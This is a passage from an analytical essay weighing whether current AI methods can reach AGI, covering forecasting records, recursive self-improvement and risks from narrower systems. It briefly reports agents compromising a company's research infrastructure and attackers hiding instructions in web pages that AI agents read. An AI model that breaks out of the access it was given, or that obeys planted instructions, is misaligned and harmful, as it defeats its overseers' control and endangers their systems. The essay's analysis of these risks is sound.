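Optimists have a poor record too. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016, Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train radiologists, and Hinton later explained that he had meant only image analysis, which is one part of the job. He had drawn a conclusion about a whole profession from success at one task, the reverse of the mistake people made about *Perceptrons*.

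More recent forecasts failed in similar ways. Marcus quotes Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, who declared "The Game is Over!" in May 2022 and said the main work left was to make models bigger, safer and more efficient. But progress on ARC-AGI-1 also required a new kind of training. Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, but in October 2025 GPT-5 scored only 57% on the ten-ability test.

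Some limits have persisted despite great efforts to remove them. Language models have confidently stated falsehoods since they first wrote fluently, and although newer models do this less, none has stopped. Researchers discovered in 2013 that tiny changes to an image could make a network misidentify it. Świechowski shows a later example in which a network mistook a banana for a toaster because of a specially designed sticker beside the banana. Nobody has found a complete defence, and attackers now exploit a related weakness in language models by hiding instructions in web pages that AI agents read.

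Unfamiliar situations still cause trouble too, as they did for Waymo's cars at the closed freeway. These weaknesses are the sceptics' best examples because they have persisted through several generations of much larger models. But they have also become less severe, which would be surprising if they reflected a fixed barrier.

### Which claims people remember

A list of famous cases is a biased sample. Newspapers report it when a machine does something an expert had called impossible, and people quote the expert for decades. But when a sceptic correctly predicts that a machine will not do something by a certain date, there is no event to report.

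The effect can be large. Suppose sceptics make 100 predictions that AI will not do something within five years, and 70 are correct. If people remember 90% of the wrong predictions but only 10% of the correct ones, they will remember 27 wrong and 7 correct. The sceptics will seem to have been wrong 79% of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

Claims without a date are even harder to score. A claim that a network will never do something can be refuted at any time, but only a proof can confirm it. Any collection of such claims will therefore contain some that have proved false and others that are still open, however good the sceptics' judgement was.

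Selection also favours the sceptics in one respect, because people who design a new test usually choose tasks that current models fail. A test that every model passes is of little use. Models therefore score lower than they would on a random sample of tasks, and later models are likely to improve on those scores. ARC-AGI-3 was hard for the models of March 2026 partly because its designers were looking for tasks that such models could not do.

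The best remedy is to write down dated predictions and score all of them later. Good examples are Marcus's five tasks for 2029 and the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which its members have begun to grade. There are still too few such records to give a reliable success rate for either side.

### How much a failure can prove

Even without a success rate, we can roughly estimate how much repeated failure should count. Suppose someone starts with a 10% belief that a limit is permanent, and that each attempted fix has a 1% chance of working if the limit is removable. Twenty failures in a row are certain if the limit is permanent and 82% likely if it is removable (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), so they should raise that belief only to about 12%.

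| Failed fixes | Chance of this if the limit is removable | Belief that the limit is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% |
| 20 | 82% | 12% |
| 100 | 37% | 23% |
| 300 | 5% | 69% |

The figures are illustrative, but they show why a current failure is weak evidence of a permanent one, and why a long record of failure is stronger evidence. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. Someone could have tried a million sets of weights in a single-layer perceptron without computing XOR, and learned nothing about a network with a hidden layer. Three hundred variations on one idea may provide little more evidence than a single attempt. For the same reason, the failure of increasingly large models on ARC-AGI-1 from 2020 to 2024 was good evidence about scaling but not about reasoning models, which hardly anyone outside the companies developing them had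 yet been able to test.

Successes are not independent either, because XOR, Blocksworld, the ARC-AGI puzzles and formal mathematics all offer verifiable rewards. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a field if they know enough about it and can get exact feedback on their answers. A long run of successes in such fields is good reason to expect more there, but much weaker evidence that models will soon manage a company well or cook in a stranger's kitchen.

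## Could AGI still be reached if each model keeps its limits?

Even if every future model keeps the limits of today's models, developers might still reach AGI by combining models into a system that can do what no single model can, or by using models to help invent a different kind of machine. The no-detour premise rules out both routes. Testing it requires a clear idea of where the current paradigm ends, because researchers may disagree about whether a route is a detour or ordinary progress.

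### What counts as the current paradigm?

The limits are well supported if the current paradigm is read most narrowly, as a language model that learns from human text and whose weights then stay fixed. Such a model cannot store anything new in its weights, and it learns about actions only from records of what people did. Genewein and colleagues point out that these records do not contain enough information about cause and effect to teach a model to make its own decisions. Suppose doctors prescribe an antibiotic when a test finds an infection, but the records omit the test. A model trained on the records correctly learns that patients who received the antibiotic usually had an infection. If it then prescribes the drug for no good reason, it may wrongly treat its own prescription as evidence of infection.

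Developers moved beyond this kind of model years ago. According to Genewein and colleagues, the training stages after pretraining, which often use reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have started to use more computation than pretraining. In these stages the model acts and the training software scores the results, so the model can learn the effects of its actions.

A second reading covers large networks that learn from reinforcement as well as text and run with tools and memory, as the leading systems of 2026 do. Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that such systems, as they stand, are not enough for AGI. But they distinguish paradigm shifts, such as completely new architectures or optimisation procedures, from evolutions of the paradigm, such as continual learning and much longer inputs. Many researchers are already working on evolutions. Genewein and colleagues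 think AGI will require some of these, but leave open whether it will also require a shift.

The broadest reading includes any neural network trained by gradient descent. It covers LeCun's world models, which are not language models and would predict an abstract description of what happens next. It also covers continual backpropagation, though one could object that resetting idle units is not a gradient step. Continual backpropagation fits the second reading less well because it keeps changing the weights, which today's products normally don't do. World models are also hard to place. Genewein and colleagues mention explicit world models as a possible paradigm shift, but discuss world models inside agents as an evolution.

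| Reading of "current paradigm" | Support for the limits | What the conclusion would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on text, with fixed weights | Strong, partly by definition | A kind of system that developers have already moved beyond |
| Large networks with reinforcement learning, tools and memory | Mixed, since several limits have shrunk as training improved | The leading systems of 2026 and their close successors |
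| Any network trained by gradients | Weak, since nobody has shown that the limits must persist | Most current research aimed at AGI |

The argument is therefore strongest when read narrowly, but its conclusion then matters least. A sceptic has to keep to one reading throughout, because evidence that a language model with fixed weights cannot accumulate skills does not show that every network trained by gradients has the same limit.

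Sceptics can also narrow what counts as a current method whenever a remedy works. When o3 solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, for example, a sceptic could say that training models to reason had already left the old paradigm behind. If every successful remedy counts as a new paradigm, nobody can refute the claim that current methods will never reach AGI, but the claim then gives no reason to think that AGI is unlikely.

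### Many models working together

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, one of which is collectives of agents. All four start from AGI, so a sceptic could accept them and still doubt that AGI will ever exist. The routes therefore do not show whether a group of agents could reach AGI when each member falls short of it.

Such groups could become very large. Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, from three factors:

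1.5 (better chips) × 2.5 (more investment) × 3 (more efficient algorithms) ≈ 11

They round this down to tenfold growth a year. Ten years of such growth would multiply effective computing power by 10 billion, enough to run more copies of a model than there are people for every copy running today. The trends may well end sooner, since investment cannot grow 2.5-fold every year indefinitely.

A group of models can avoid some of the limits of its members. Suppose a company needs a system that knows bookkeeping, contract law and Japanese. One model that learned these in turn might forget the first while learning the third. Developers could instead train three copies of the same model, each in one subject, so that no copy loses a skill by learning another, and have a fourth send every task to the right copy. A contract in Japanese would still be difficult, because the copy that knows the law might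 read Japanese badly and the copy that reads Japanese might miss a legal trap. They would have to pass the work back and forth, and some problems require a single model to have both kinds of knowledge at once.

Adding members also helps less when they make the same mistakes. If n advisers are equally accurate and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is ρ, averaging their estimates is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

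n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A thousand advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and to only two if the correlation is 0.5. Copies of one model share their weights and therefore many of their errors. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, with the same general model playing every role under different instructions. The groups gain mainly from working in parallel. The researchers consider it an open question whether near-identical models can be more intelligent as a group than individually.

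Even a varied group of models cannot complete a step that none of its members can. The mine pumps worked because each could lift water part of the way. Similarly, a group of models can complete any task that divides into parts that at least one member can do, which includes a great deal of office and software work. But if no model can form a fundamentally new concept, it's unclear how a million of them could. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the abstraction barrier. They suggest that larger and faster groups might exceed human ability despite the barrier, but that overcoming it may require a paradigm shift.

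The abstraction barrier is one of seven frictions that they think could slow or stop progress from AGI to superintelligence.

| Friction | What might counter it |
|---|---|
| Good training data run out | Simulations and data that models generate by acting |
| Money, chips or energy run short | Income from AI and more efficient systems |
| Neural networks are insufficient for AGI | New methods, which AI short of AGI may help to find |
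| Research gets harder as the easy ideas run out | AI researchers that choose and test ideas more efficiently |
| Models cannot form new concepts from raw data | Larger collectives, or learning through interaction |
| Nobody can measure general ability quickly, especially above the human level | AI that helps to write and mark tests |
| Governments or companies deliberately slow down | Commercial and international competition |

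Genewein and colleagues do not claim to know which of these frictions will matter. The third is essentially the sceptics' conclusion. Genewein and colleagues respond by rejecting the no-detour premise, because a system that is not AGI may still help people find a method that works.

### AI that helps to invent its successor

Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, or RSI, although for now people do much of the improving. Genewein and colleagues compare two of its mechanisms to human evolution. AI can write better code and designs for the next generation of models, which resembles genetic change. It can also leave proofs, programs and other useful data for the next model to learn from, as people leave books to their children. The series of models could therefore keep learning even if each model's weights stayed fixed after its release.

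The most detailed outside evidence on how far this has gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Their main public measure, an index that combines many benchmark scores, has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

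The result depends on the models and methods used. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see a single jump instead of a faster trend. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Outsiders cannot check much of the remaining evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

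Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also found AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" that suggest such contributions could come soon.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar division of labour. It reports that agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays' worth of work for every human workday, while people still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

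OpenAI published newer figures in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Researchers probably delegated the tasks that agents were most likely to complete, so agents might complete a smaller share of all research tasks of that length. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents finished the delegated tasks without human help, and that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models.

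A 46% success rate is useful to a researcher who can check the work and redo the failures, but it is far too low for an agent working alone on a long project. If the project consisted of five such tasks, and the agent had an independent 46% chance of completing each, it would finish the project only about 2% of the time.

This indirect route does not require AI to work alone. Astronomers needed telescopes to find Neptune's moons, even though a telescope makes no discoveries by itself. Similarly, if AI helps people invent a system that learns as they do, it will have helped to bring about AGI, even though people chose the direction. The sceptic might then be right that AGI will not be a language model, but anyone who had concluded from this that AGI was not coming would have been wrong.

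### Are experiments the bottleneck?

Faster researchers may not produce much faster research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how much extra labour it would take to double progress. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Models improve through more computing power in training and through better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress rises from two units to four, and computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three.

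Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally, so with no extra computing power, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in finding methods. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the speed-up in finding methods at two to three times, so labour must speed up four to nine times. Researchers also tend to find the easiest improvements first, which raises Cotra's estimate for labour to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, though people often misjudge their own productivity.

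Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that computing power for experiments would not have stayed on its old path. A company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to let them run more experiments. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but experiments use computing power too. Tadepalli uses this formula:

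progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

The table shows how much labour would have to speed up for progress in methods to double.

| Computing power for experiments, relative to the old trend | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|
| The same | 3.5 times |
| 2 times | 2.0 times |
| 3 times | 1.4 times |

The more computing power the company added, the less AI must have contributed. Tadepalli concludes that AI directly accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's guess of about 80%.

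The formula also assumes that extra labour always helps. It implies that, with the same computing power, a hundred times the labour would make progress about thirteen times as fast. But if every researcher were already waiting for experiments to finish, extra labour would achieve nothing. Research may fall between these cases, since careful thought can replace some experiments but not all. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease, but Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

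AI may also help researchers choose better experiments and so run fewer of them, but good ideas may become rarer. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their traditional rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If AI research follows the same pattern, the help from AI must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. This could prevent an explosive acceleration. But chips did keep improving. Harder research, like the slow tests in Luuk's simulation, delays discoveries without ruling them out.

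### New ideas and well-specified tasks

A more serious objection is that AI may speed up only the parts of research that matter least for reaching AGI. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which software or another language model can grade. According to the assessment, the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. If AGI requires an idea as different from today's methods as neural networks were from hand-written rules, help with debugging and monitoring might not bring it any closer.

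Researchers can automatically score forgetting, one of the known limits, so agents could test thousands of possible remedies without a person judging each one. Several known remedies are simple, such as changing one constant in the optimiser's formula, and agents can search for more like them without a grand theory of learning. However, a method that scores well on a test of forgetting might fail in a real job. Genewein and colleagues regard the lack of a fast, reliable measure of general intelligence as one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive improvement.

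The evidence on research judgement is less encouraging, since newer models did no better than chance at matching experts' preferences between safety proposals in TASTE. This may be because models can learn from the results of experiments, while people have to judge a proposal before anyone knows whether it will work. Inventing a new paradigm probably requires this kind of judgement, since its early results may be worse than those of the established method. For a long time, most researchers thought other approaches were more promising than neural networks.

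Even so, a model may be able to help while it still has these limits. In experiments by Qin and colleagues, agents without their history did nearly as well by the deadline as agents with it. Agents given relevant notes began differently from those given shuffled notes or none, but their final results were not consistently better. Memory may matter much more in a project that lasts for years, but people can supply the long-term direction while models do the shorter tasks. OpenAI describes its own research in roughly this way.

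To defend the no-detour premise, a sceptic would have to show either that no better kind of system is possible or that AI cannot help people find one. The first is the general impossibility claim again, which nobody has proved. The second is hard to maintain now that AI speeds up research at leading companies, even if by less than METR thinks. A sceptic can still argue that AI will improve today's systems without contributing the one idea that AGI needs. That may be true, but it is a prediction about future research that the limits of present models do not establish.

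### Danger without AGI

If the impossibility argument held and there were no way around the limits, current methods could not lead to a machine that outperforms people at everything and escapes their control. This would remove one of the main reasons to fear a catastrophe. But a system does not have to be general to be dangerous. One that could break into computers better than any expert might do enormous damage, even if it forgot each attack and could not run a shop.

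OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows that such concerns already apply to systems with the limits sceptics describe. On 20 July, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 7 August, it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Genewein and colleagues also cite work in which AI found nearly a thousand flaws in the widely used Linux operating system that could give an intruder greater control of a computer. The AI drafted repairs, but an attacker could use the same ability to find flaws to exploit.

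These abilities would spread even if the best models stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls about fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten. Criminals could therefore gain a capability that only a few governments and companies can afford today, even without any progress towards AGI.

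Some limits could make accidents worse. If an agent with fixed weights has a dangerous fault, every copy has it until developers retrain the model or add a safeguard. People may also give such agents more responsibility than they can handle, particularly after seeing them do well on tests.

A powerful model does not necessarily threaten a catastrophe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, although it thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

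Suppose someone estimates a 10% chance of catastrophe from AGI and a separate 2% chance from narrower systems. If the impossibility argument then makes them 80% confident that AGI is unattainable, the first figure falls to 2%, and the total falls from about 12% to about 4%. Half of the remaining risk would come from narrower systems, which the argument does not cover. Protecting computer networks, restricting access to dangerous capabilities and monitoring agents would therefore still be worthwhile, whether or not anyone builds AGI.
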